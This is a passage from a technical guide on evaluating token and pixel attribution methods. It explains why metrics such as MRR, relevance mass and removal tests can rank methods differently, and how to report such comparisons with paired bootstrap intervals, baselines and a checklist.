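Kendall's tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five methods make ten pairs. On GPT-2 small, top-2 hits and MRR order all ten pairs the same way, so tau is 1.0. MRR and mass differ only in how they order ALTI-Logit and LRP, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. MRR and per-token accuracy agree on four pairs and disagree on six, so tau is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2.

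| Model | Hits and MRR | MRR and mass | MRR and PTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| BERT large | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama 1B | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The values 0.91 and 0.95 come from ties, which require a longer formula. Pooling the models gives 52 pairs. MRR reverses the top-2 hits order in 1 pair, the mass order in 5, and the per-token accuracy order in 29, the last being about as many as expected by chance.

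*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) compares 14 metrics on images and treats two as potentially redundant only if their tau is above 0.9. That threshold is sensible, but tau is a coarse measure when only four or five methods are ranked. Two random orders of five methods have a tau of at least 0.8 about 4% of the time, and two random orders of four methods reach 0.67 one time in six. The BERT figures for MRR and mass are therefore weak evidence of agreement.

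Tau also gives easy pairs as much weight as hard ones. On GPT-2 small, for example, any reasonable metric ranks ALTI-Logit above gradient×input. Among the three best methods on that model, the tau between MRR and mass is only 0.33. For someone choosing between those three, the 0.33 is the relevant figure, not the 0.8.

Two metrics may also agree closely just because they work in similar ways. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between metrics to how similar their mechanisms are to each other and to the method they score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with methods that score pieces of the context in a language model's prompt. Two of its metrics, Drop@k and LDS, rank the methods similarly, but both tend to favour methods based on leaving pieces out. A third metric, APS, changes the order, mainly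 on the two Qwen models. Top-2 hits and MRR are also similar, since both use only ranks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

### Dot product against MRR

Yin and Neubig's results contain many more reversals. The table gives the dot product and MRR of their three contrastive methods for GPT-2 on all eleven BLiMP sets, with the highest value of each in bold.

| Sentence set | Gradient norm: dot, MRR | Gradient×input: dot, MRR | Erasure: dot, MRR |
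|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | **0.834**, 0.809 | −0.019, 0.791 | 0.603, **0.964** |
| Pronoun number | **0.841**, 0.677 | 0.084, 0.860 | 0.604, **0.951** |
| Verb and its arguments | **0.463**, **0.749** | 0.069, 0.412 | 0.125, 0.500 |
| Determiner and noun | **0.275**, 0.406 | 0.162, **0.603** | 0.031, 0.363 |
| The same, irregular nouns | **0.286**, 0.380 | 0.046, **0.507** | 0.026, 0.352 |
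| Determiner, adjective and noun | 0.210, 0.267 | 0.141, 0.482 | **0.305**, **0.680** |
| The same, irregular nouns | 0.205, 0.256 | 0.111, 0.448 | **0.313**, **0.686** |
| Negative polarity | **0.456**, **0.787** | 0.144, 0.759 | 0.160, 0.684 |
| Subject and verb, with a distractor | **0.408**, 0.619 | 0.223, **0.631** | 0.190, 0.502 |
| Subject and verb, irregular plurals | **0.676**, 0.843 | 0.348, **0.864** | 0.264, 0.673 |
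| Subject and verb, regular plurals | **0.756**, **0.909** | 0.371, 0.889 | 0.584, 0.836 |

The reversal between gradient norm and erasure on the pronoun gender sentences also appears with GPT-Neo. Gradient norm scores higher than erasure on the dot product (0.785 to 0.637) but lower on MRR (0.815 to 0.903).

The eleven sets give 33 pairs of methods, and the two metrics rank 11 of those pairs differently. Nine of the 11 involve gradient norm, which in every case ranks higher on the dot product and lower on MRR. Random variation would produce reversals in both directions, so the pattern points to a bias in the dot product, which gives an advantage to methods with all-positive scores, such as gradient norm.

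That is one of several possible causes of a reversal. The evaluator often can't identify the cause from the averages alone and needs the scores for individual sentences.

### A narrow win over a rival

It helps to split each method's positive attribution into three parts and record the margin, which is the evidence's share minus that of the highest-scoring other token.

| Method | Evidence | Attractor | Other words | Margin | Rank of "keys" |
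|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 | 1 |
| B | 45% | 50% | 5% | −0.05 | 2 |

B scores lower than A on reciprocal rank because of one word. If B moved 0.03 from "cabinet" to "keys", "keys" would rank first and the reciprocal rank would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the mass would rise only from 0.45 to 0.48. A histogram of the margins shows how common such cases are. If many sentences have margins close to zero, small changes in the scores could undo a lead on the rank metrics.

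A histogram of the evidence's rank shows where a lead in MRR comes from. On BERT base, AttnLRP and gradient norm both rank the subject in the top two in 77.5% of sentences, but gradient norm's MRR is higher by 0.013. Moving the subject from second place to first adds 0.5 to a sentence's reciprocal rank, so if the methods do equally well on the remaining sentences, gradient norm puts the subject first in 2.6 percentage points more of them. On BERT large, LRP has slightly more top-2 hits but gradient norm has the higher MRR, which is the only case where the two metrics disagree. The same reasoning explains this, because it gives gradient norm about 6 percentage points more first places than LRP.

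Changing k can have a similar effect. Drop@k measures how much the output changes after removing the k highest-scoring pieces of the context. In one set of results for Llama 3 8B in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, the methods TracLLM and ContextCite score 14.31 and 34.07 at k = 1, but both score 54.02 at k = 5. TracLLM apparently finds much the same important pieces but often fails to rank the most important one first.

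The evaluator should also record which word scores higher than the evidence. For B it is the attractor, and its positive score would mean that a singular noun pushed the model towards "are". That is a serious error unless the model really behaves that way, so B's lead on mass is a poor reason to prefer it. If the higher-scoring word were one like "few", which also signals a plural, the evidence label would more likely be wrong.

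### Small scores on many tokens

A scores lower than B on relevance mass because it spreads 30% of its relevance over four minor words. None of these words ranks near the top, so they don't affect the pointing game or mean reciprocal rank.

One can detect this by computing the effective number of tokens, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals n when n tokens share the attribution equally, and it is 3.6 for A and 2.2 for B. One can also set small scores to zero and recompute the mass. With a cutoff of 0.15, A's mass rises to 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%, and B's to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%, so the reversal disappears. The cutoff check is useful only as a diagnosis, because the cutoff is arbitrary and benefits diffuse methods most.

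Per-token accuracy gives a clue here, because subtracting it from 1 gives the share of tokens with the wrong sign, most of them non-evidence tokens with positive scores. For the five reversals, the shares are:

| Model | Method ahead on MRR | Method ahead on mass |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Gradient norm, 96% | AttnLRP, 62% |
| BERT large | Gradient norm, 96% | LRP, 59% |
| GPT-2 small | ALTI-Logit, 67% | LRP, 56% |
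| GPT-2 XL | ALTI-Logit, 68% | LRP, 61% |
| Llama 3B | LRP, 77% | ALTI-Logit, 70% |

In every case, the method with the lower relevance mass has more tokens with the wrong sign. This suggests that ALTI-Logit finds the subject more often than LRP on GPT-2 but also gives some credit to more of the other words. This isn't proof, because the table counts positive scores without measuring their size, and there are only five cases, from three model families.

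A few very high scores outside the evidence can also lower the mass with little effect on the ranking. To distinguish these outliers from many small scores, the evaluator can plot the cumulative share of the attribution outside the evidence, starting from its largest score. With outliers the curve rises steeply and then flattens, while with many small scores it rises slowly. On the CLEVR-XAI images, Arras and colleagues still found largely the same order of methods under both metrics. With few exceptions, the same variant of a method also scored best on both.

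### Scores that are all positive

Method C ties with A on reciprocal rank, but its rescaled dot product, 0.33, is the lowest of the three because its negative scores count towards the total by which its score on "keys" is divided. Before interpreting any reversal that involves a sum of scores, the evaluator should check what share of each method's scores is negative. If one method has no negative scores and another has many, the evaluator should replace the dot product with RMA and see whether the reversal remains.

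Erasure ranks the evidence better than gradient norm on the pronoun gender sentences, but Yin and Neubig's published averages don't show whether it also has a higher RMA. If they divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores, as seems likely, gradient norm's RMA equals its dot product, 0.834, because its scores are never negative. When a method gives negative scores, as erasure can, RMA is at least as high as the dot product and can be much higher. Erasure's RMA could therefore be anywhere from 0.603 to nearly 1.

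RMA removes the bias in chance levels, but all-positive scores can still affect the result. On BERT base, gradient norm can't score a word below zero, so even irrelevant words add to the total. AttnLRP can give a word a negative score, which RMA ignores. Taking absolute values for both methods shows how much of AttnLRP's lead comes from this difference. If the lead disappears, AttnLRP's advantage is that it identifies some words as evidence against the output, which is a real advantage only if those negative scores are right.

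### Several evidence tokens

Reciprocal rank depends on the highest-ranked evidence token, while relevance mass adds up the scores of all the evidence tokens. Suppose there are two evidence tokens. One method gives them 0.35 and 0.05, and gives the top non-evidence token 0.30. Another gives them 0.30 each, and gives the top non-evidence token 0.35. The first method has a reciprocal rank of 1 and a mass of 0.40, and the second has 1/2 and 0.60. If the model needs both tokens, the second explanation is better, although its reciprocal rank is lower.

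To check whether evidence that spans several tokens causes the reversal, the evaluator can compute the metrics separately for each number of evidence tokens. If the reversal occurs only where there are several, they are probably the cause. The published figures already make this unlikely for BERT base, where only 3.3% of subjects have more than one token. If AttnLRP and gradient norm had equal mass on the single-token subjects, AttnLRP would have to lead by 0.45 on the others to produce its overall lead of 0.015. On GPT-2 small, where 15% of subjects have several tokens, LRP would need to lead ALTI-Logit by 0.17 on them, which is large but possible.

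Methods may also differ in how well they handle evidence spread over a whole text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests methods on Llama 3.1 8B by masking tokens. Several are competitive on factual recall and reading comprehension, where the answer depends on one span. On film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, every method except the paper's own does much worse. The overall score of gradient×input, for example, falls from 29.15 on reading comprehension to 1.69 on reviews. A ranking based on single-word evidence may therefore not hold for documents, even if every metric produces the same ranking.

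### Averages over different sentences

Two metrics can favor different methods on average without favoring different methods on any single sentence. Suppose method X ranks the evidence first in two sentences, with masses of 0.35 and 0.40. Method Y ranks it second in the first sentence, with a mass of 0.30, and first in the second, with a mass of 0.70. X has the higher MRR (1 against 0.75), and Y has the higher mean mass (0.50 against 0.375). In the first sentence, X is better on both metrics. In the second, both methods rank the evidence first, so Y's larger mass raises its mean mass but can't raise its reciprocal rank any further.

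A cross-table can show why the metrics disagree. For each sentence, the evaluator records which method ranks the evidence higher (or that they tie) and which puts more relevance mass on it, then counts the combinations. If most of the mass leader's advantage comes from sentences where both methods rank the evidence first, the two metrics are measuring different strengths. In that case, the rank leader finds the evidence more reliably, while the mass leader concentrates more relevance on it once found.

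Sentence length can have a similar effect. Relevance mass falls faster than MRR as texts get longer, so differences between methods on short sentences usually affect the average mass more than differences on long ones. A method that does well on short sentences may then lead on mass, even if another leads on MRR by doing well on long sentences. Comparing results by length band will show whether this has happened.

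Even with a single metric, the ranking can also depend on the type of sentence. In Ferrando and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small, gradient norm has a higher MRR than ALTI-Logit on passives like "Gerald is hated by the teachers" (0.751 to 0.499), but a much lower one on sentences with a distractor between subject and verb (0.617 to 0.949). In a mixture of these two types, gradient norm would have the higher average if passives made up more than about 57% of the sentences.

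*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much a metric's ranking of methods varies between examples. A value of 1 means that the metric ranks the methods in the same order for every example, and 0 means that the orders are no more consistent than chance. A low alpha suggests that no one method is best throughout, and that the evaluator should look for the groups of sentences on which each does well. The average can still be correct, since a small advantage can be real over thousands of sentences.

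### When a reversal is too small to interpret

Two metrics rank a pair of methods in opposite orders only if the difference between the methods is real on both metrics. If it is real on only one, the other metric doesn't separate the methods, so the metrics don't conflict.

The first check is whether sampling error could explain the reversal. The evaluator can draw sentences at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, recompute both metrics for both methods, and repeat this a thousand times. If the reversal appears in nearly all the samples, chance variation between sentences is unlikely to explain it. Each sample must use the same sentences for both methods, because the comparison depends on how their scores differ on each sentence.

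Sampling error is a minor problem for the Wikipedia sentences. The difference between two reciprocal ranks lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1. BERT base completed about 27,600 sentences correctly, so the standard error of the average difference is at most 0.006. Gradient norm's lead of 0.013 on MRR is at least twice that, and probably several times the actual standard error.

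Choices in the evaluation matter more. Gradient norm's 0.013 lead over AttnLRP on MRR could come from reporting the better of two gradient norms, an advantage that AttnLRP did not have. Labelling errors and split words could shift the figures by a similar amount. The gap on mass is similarly small, at 0.015, so it is reasonable to treat the two methods as tied on BERT base. On BERT large, gradient norm leads LRP on MRR by a somewhat larger margin, 0.030, but the difference of 0.010 on mass is too small to support a claim that the metrics conflict.

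The comparison between ALTI-Logit and LRP on GPT-2 XL is clearer. ALTI-Logit leads by 0.098 on MRR, while LRP leads by only 0.005 on mass. In the worst case, wrong labels in 0.25% of the sentences (about 67) could produce LRP's lead on mass. ALTI-Logit therefore ranks the subject better on this model, and the two methods are about equal on mass.

On GPT-2 small, the gaps of 0.102 on MRR and 0.025 on mass are both large enough to take seriously. The five methods' scores span 0.455 on MRR and 0.215 on mass, so the gaps are 22% and 12% of the range. Labelling errors could explain the gap on mass only if they affected at least 1.25% of the sentences and nearly all favoured LRP as much as possible. The reversal probably reflects a real difference between the methods, and the sign counts offer a possible explanation.

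The reversal on Llama 3B is similar in size (0.065 on MRR and 0.025 on mass) but harder to interpret. On the 1B model, ALTI-Logit beats LRP on both metrics, so the order on MRR depends on model size. The begin-of-text token, which gets much of ALTI-Logit's relevance on Llama 1B, may also be outranking the subject on Llama 3B. It makes sense to rescore the attributions without that token before looking for a deeper cause.

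## Choosing metrics and reporting a comparison

The right metric depends on what someone will do with the attributions.

| Use of the attributions | Metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks only at the top token of each example | Pointing game, k = 1 | The person never sees the token in second place, so it should earn nothing |
| A person reads down a ranked list until something useful turns up | MRR | Every extra token costs the reader time, and a near miss is still worth something |
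| A program adds up scores over spans, sentences or documents | Relevance mass | Sums depend on the sizes of the scores, including small ones that never get near the top |
| The output needs several evidence tokens together | Average precision or relevance rank accuracy | MRR gives full marks for finding just one of them |

Relevance rank accuracy is easier to explain, while average precision gives some credit for evidence that ranks just below the cutoff.

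A comparison written for other researchers may be used for different purposes, so it should report one rank metric and one mass metric. Each kind reveals errors that the other misses, as Methods A and B illustrate. MRR and RMA are sensible defaults when there is one evidence token, and average precision and RMA when there are several. The same ranks also give pointing game accuracy, which can go in an appendix.

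The evaluator should choose both metrics before seeing any results. Arras and colleagues report four metrics, and on BERT base, someone who chose among them afterwards could argue for any of three methods.

New metrics need extra care when a paper introduces them alongside a new method, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* does. Its Dependent Sentence Attribution metric rewards attribution on the marked evidence, which is always in the second part of the input, and penalises attribution on the first part. That may be reasonable to measure, but readers can tell whether the metric's details favour HETA only if the same attributions are also scored on an established metric such as RMA.

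### The procedure

1. **Fix the examples.** Score every method on the same ones, including those where a method returns only zeros. In the CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues discarded not only Grad-CAM's blank heatmaps but also integrated-gradients results with a numerical error above 1%.
2. **Fix the target.** Every method explains the same logit difference, with the same alternative word.
3. **Fix the rules for handling scores.** These cover negative scores, ties, special tokens and the aggregation of split words.
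4. **Compute the baselines.** These are the chance level of each example and the positional rules, such as picking the first noun.
5. **Save both metrics for every example.** Averages alone don't allow a paired comparison, so the file of individual scores is worth publishing.
6. **Put a paired bootstrap interval around each difference between methods.**
7. **Break the results down by length and by distance,** meaning the number of tokens between the evidence and the predicted word. A method that favours recent tokens looks good when the evidence is close. Distance tends to grow with length, so a large test set should be split by both at once.

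### A small comparison with invented numbers

Suppose methods S and T explain the verb in 200 sentences, and both always rank the subject first or second.

| | T ranks the subject first | T ranks it second |
|---|---|---|
| S ranks the subject first | 120 | 30 |
| S ranks it second | 14 | 36 |

S has an MRR of (150 + 50 × ½) / 200 = 0.875, and T has (134 + 66 × ½) / 200 = 0.835. To test whether chance could explain the gap of 0.040, the evaluator draws 200 sentences with replacement, recomputes the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval, which runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. Because the interval excludes zero, S's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

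Paired resampling makes the interval this narrow because the 156 sentences on which S and T tie add nothing to the gap. Resampling the two methods separately would give an interval from just below 0 to 0.08, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the data don't show a difference between them.

Suppose also that S has a mean relevance mass of 0.41 and T has 0.43, and that their per-sentence differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The interval for S's mean minus T's then runs from about −0.05 to 0.01. It includes zero, so the test doesn't show which has the higher mean. The correct conclusion is that S ranks the subject better and the mass result is undecided.

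The positional baseline changes the picture. A rule that always picks the first noun finds the subject in 140 of the 200 sentences.

| Sentences | Number | S, top token is the subject | T, top token is the subject | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noun is the subject | 140 | 125 (89%) | 101 (72%) | 100% |
| First noun is not the subject | 60 | 25 (42%) | 33 (55%) | 0% |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) | 134 (67%) | 70% |

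S beats the rule by only five percentage points overall, and it does worse than T wherever the rule fails. Its lead over T depends on how many test sentences open with their subject. If fewer than about 44% did, T would score higher. An evaluator who reported only the two MRRs and the interval would mislead most readers without making a statistical error.

The bootstrap assumes that the examples are independent. The 39,761 simple questions in CLEVR-XAI share 10,000 pictures, so the evaluator should resample pictures, not questions. Sentences built from one template should likewise be resampled together. The interval also doesn't show whether the result would hold for another training run of the same model. Bastings and colleagues state that all their results come from a single checkpoint and a single run. Comparing five methods involves ten pairs, so one or two of the 95% intervals could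 exclude zero by chance. Using 99.5% intervals corrects for this.

Very small test sets can reveal only very large differences. With the spread of scores in the example above, seven sentences would give an interval extending about 0.17 on either side of the estimate. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods on seven prompts. It runs them through six models, but the forty-two results are not equivalent to results from forty-two different prompts.

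### Tuning on the benchmark

Many attribution methods have settings to choose. In the CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method for each metric, just as they chose the best of ten ways of combining colour scores.

They allowed tuning against the evidence labels because they wanted to compare the methods thoroughly, though they acknowledge that someone explaining a model in practice has no such labels. They also point out that this departs from the normal machine learning practice of tuning on one set of data and reporting results on another. The argument for tuning has some force, because a poor default setting can make a good method look useless, and the comparison then measures the setting rather than the method.

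With nearly 40,000 questions, picking the best of many settings raises a score very little by chance. The larger problem is that the scores describe methods tuned using the known evidence. For integrated gradients, the original baseline, a plain black image, gave a mass accuracy of 0.27, while a grey one chosen from the training data gave 0.71. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors suggest, leaving it little better than the plain gradient. LRP needs no baseline or noise level, although Arras and colleagues did choose among its propagation rules.

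Tuning also favours methods with more settings. Arras and colleagues list five noise levels, four sample sizes and four variants for SmoothGrad. With the ten ways of combining colours, these give up to 800 combinations, compared with three for Grad-CAM.

They then partially checked the chosen settings on a second set of harder questions. On the simple questions, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the plain gradient. On the harder ones, with the strictest evidence labels, it was 0.49 against 0.45. SmoothGrad still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.04, as one would expect if the tuning had inflated its score on the simple questions. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so the smaller lead is only suggestive.

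Luck also matters on small test sets. If ten settings of method S were equally good and their scores varied independently, then on 200 sentences the best of the ten would look about 0.02 better than it is, half of S's lead over T. The scores of settings tested on the same sentences tend to rise and fall together, so the real effect would be smaller.

Settings matter just as much for text. Bastings and colleagues ran integrated gradients on BERT with different baselines and with either logits or probabilities as the target. For single-token shortcuts in long film reviews, precision ranged from 0.21 to 0.99. They published the results for every configuration, which is best when space allows. Otherwise, the evaluator should tune every method on half of the data, with the same number of attempts for each, and report its score on the other half beside its score with default settings. In their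 2025 study, Arras and colleagues were stricter and left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, partly because users can't tune them without known evidence. They still tried two gradient norms and reported the better one.

### Removal tests

Evidence scores can be computed only when the evidence is known, and they don't measure how the output changes when the input changes. Removal tests measure that change and need no labels. The evaluator deletes or masks the tokens that a method scored highest and records how far the output falls.

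Two common versions use a set of top-scoring tokens. Comprehensiveness is how much the output's probability falls when those tokens are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when everything else is deleted, so lower is better. In the running example, suppose the model chooses only between "are" and "is", with a logit difference of 2.0 on the full text, which gives "are" a probability of 0.88. Deleting "keys" lowers the difference to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the comprehensiveness of "keys" is 0.50. If "keys" alone gives a difference of 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the sufficiency is 0.06. "Keys" is therefore a good explanation by both measures.

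Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different results for the same token. In "Few keys to the old cabinet", "few" alone may be enough for the model to predict "are", so "few" scores well on sufficiency. But its comprehensiveness is close to zero, because the model still predicts "are" from "keys" when "few" is deleted.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting, from the attribution scores, how the output responds to small changes in the input. It therefore depends on the sizes of the scores, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which tokens are selected.

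They argue that the choice of metric has to follow from what the explanation claims. Comprehensiveness is the right test if the claim is that the model needed these tokens, and sufficiency is the right test if the claim is that these tokens were enough. This is more useful than asking which measure is correct in general, though they concede that a real setting may leave some choices open. They found this when they examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons to give people refused credit.

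A removal test must also match the attribution it evaluates. Nguyen requires the test to alter only the tokens that could receive attribution and to rescore the same quantity the method explained. In tests that met this requirement, attribution rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets when tokens were deleted in ranked order and on 78% when they were put back in that order. This shows that the rankings carry information, but beating a random order is a weak test.

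#### How to delete a token

Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. The evaluator can delete the token, replace it with a mask or hide it from the attention mechanism, and the results may depend on which method is used.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how much this can matter on pictures of handwritten digits. Lower scores are better:

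| Method | Pixels replaced with noise | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Plain gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the replacement moves LRP from last place to first, and both replacements are in common use. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a researcher could search for the setting that favours a preferred method. They propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

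They add that tests against a known region are harder to manipulate, because these usually have one setting or none, while removal tests have at least three. That advantage is smaller for text, because an evaluator who scores token attributions against evidence still has to decide how to handle negative scores, split words, ties and special tokens. Their remedy works here too. If S beats T under every reasonable combination of rules, the result doesn't depend on which of those combinations the evaluator chooses.

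#### LRP against leave-one-out

You et al. compared attribution methods on BERT with two removal tests, using short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). The first test correlates a method's scores with leave-one-out scores (erasure). The second removes tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant, and measures how much higher the output stays when the least relevant tokens go first.

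| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Plain LRP | **0.52** | 0.79 | **0.26** | **6.75** |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | **0.83** | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

AttnLRP's lead on deletion tests holds only for SST. On IMDB, plain LRP is ahead on both tests, though only by 0.01 on the correlation.

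The top row is more surprising. Leave-one-out measures the exact effect of removing one token, yet its deletion gap on IMDB is less than half that of either version of LRP. The likely reason is that a long review states its verdict many times, so removing any one word changes little. Leave-one-out therefore gives low scores to words that matter a great deal together, and its scores poorly predict the effect of removing twenty tokens.

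Removal tests divide into rank and mass measures, much as evidence scores do. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces the method Grad-ELLM. It came second on deletion with a Llama model and third with a Mistral model, and did slightly worse on insertion. The paper attributes this to dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can swap the order of two words. Grad-ELLM did better on the paper's own metrics, which depend less on exact order. The explanation is plausible, but the same paper again introduced both the method and the metrics.

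### Whether the scores predict usefulness to people

An explanation can point to the right evidence and still not help anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this by asking 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Participants saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap.

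Nguyen and colleagues took 150 correctly classified photographs from each of two collections, one general and one of dog breeds, and correlated each heatmap's evidence scores with people's accuracy on that photograph. The correlations were highest for Grad-CAM on the general collection, at 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for overlap (the area shared by the heatmap and a box around the object, divided by the area that either one covers). A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For the other three combinations of method and collection, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

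These figures probably understate the relationship. Judging by the number of participants and trials, each photograph received about two answers for each type of explanation. Accuracy on a single photograph is therefore mostly 0%, 50% or 100%, which would weaken even a strong correlation. The analysis also compares photographs within one method, whereas a benchmark compares methods.

The heatmaps also had little benefit on average. On the general collection, including pictures altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.4% of the time with no heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with extremal perturbation, the mask-based method. People shown three similar training photographs instead of a heatmap were right 76.1% of the time. On dog breeds, people were right 56.7% of the time with extremal perturbation's heatmaps and 61.7% with no heatmap.

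A high evidence score is not a reason to expect users to make better decisions, although Yin and Neubig's study of GPT-2 found a small gain in the expected direction. People may use highlighted text differently, and claiming that their decisions improve requires giving them the task and measuring how they do.

### When evidence scores and removal tests conflict

If S has the higher MRR but T does better on a removal test, the first thing to check is whether the two tests used the same sentences and target. For BERT base, AttnLRP scores higher than plain LRP on the rank and mass metrics of Arras and colleagues, while You and colleagues find plain LRP much closer to leave-one-out on SST. The first result concerns verb agreement, and the second concerns sentiment in a model fine-tuned for that task. The results don't contradict each other, and they shouldn't be combined into a verdict on which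 method is more faithful.

If the sentences and target are the same, the evaluator can compare the effects of deleting the evidence and deleting each method's top token in each sentence. Where deleting the top token has the larger effect, either the model relies on that token or the deletion broke the sentence. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator changes "keys" to "key", as in the earlier check, and "cabinet" to "cabinets", then compares how far each change moves the logit difference. Both changes leave the sentence intact.

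If the output follows "keys", the label is right and the deletion is misleading, so the evidence score should get more weight. If it follows "cabinet", the label is wrong for that sentence, and a method that highlights "cabinet" is right. If both words matter, the label is incomplete and the evaluator should report both tests without picking a winner. If both tests pass these checks, the methods have different strengths. S is better for finding the decisive word, and T is better for predicting what happens when many words are deleted.

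The CLEVR-XAI results also conflict with an earlier randomisation test, in which researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmaps changed. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test, while Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, failed. On CLEVR-XAI, however, Guided Backpropagation was among the better methods and Grad-CAM was the worst. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far removed from the actual prediction to compare methods finely.

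Their figures partly support them. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its relevance on objects and 58% on the object in question. Each picture has at least three objects, so a method that ignored the question would put at most roughly a quarter of its relevance on that object. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps must therefore depend on how this network handles the question. But this doesn't account for the failure on other networks. Randomising the weights takes little compute, so it is sensible to run that test on the network being explained before relying on either result.

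### Checklist for judging a published comparison

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It centers on choices such as what counts as a feature being absent and which reference input the method uses. The questions below concern how to evaluate attributions.

- **Evidence.** Who or what chose the evidence tokens, and did anyone check that the model relies on them? If not, the scores measure plausibility.
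- **Examples.** Did every method get the same examples, including those where it failed? How many were there?
- **Target.** Did every method explain the same output, and does the evidence actually decide that output?
- **Metrics.** Is there at least one rank metric and one mass metric? If the paper invented its own, does it also report a standard one?
- **Rules.** Does the paper state how it treated negative scores, ties, split words and special tokens?
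- **Baselines.** Are there random scores and a positional rule, and does the winner beat both?
- **Tuning.** Did the authors choose settings on the test data, and did each method get the same number of attempts?
- **Uncertainty.** Are there paired intervals for the differences? If not, could a few mislabelled examples account for the gap?
- **Breakdown.** Does the winner also win on long inputs and on distant evidence?
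- **Removal tests.** Do they agree with the evidence scores, and do they still agree with another way of deleting tokens?
- **Claims.** Does the conclusion stay within the models, language and task tested? If it says the explanations help people, did people take part?
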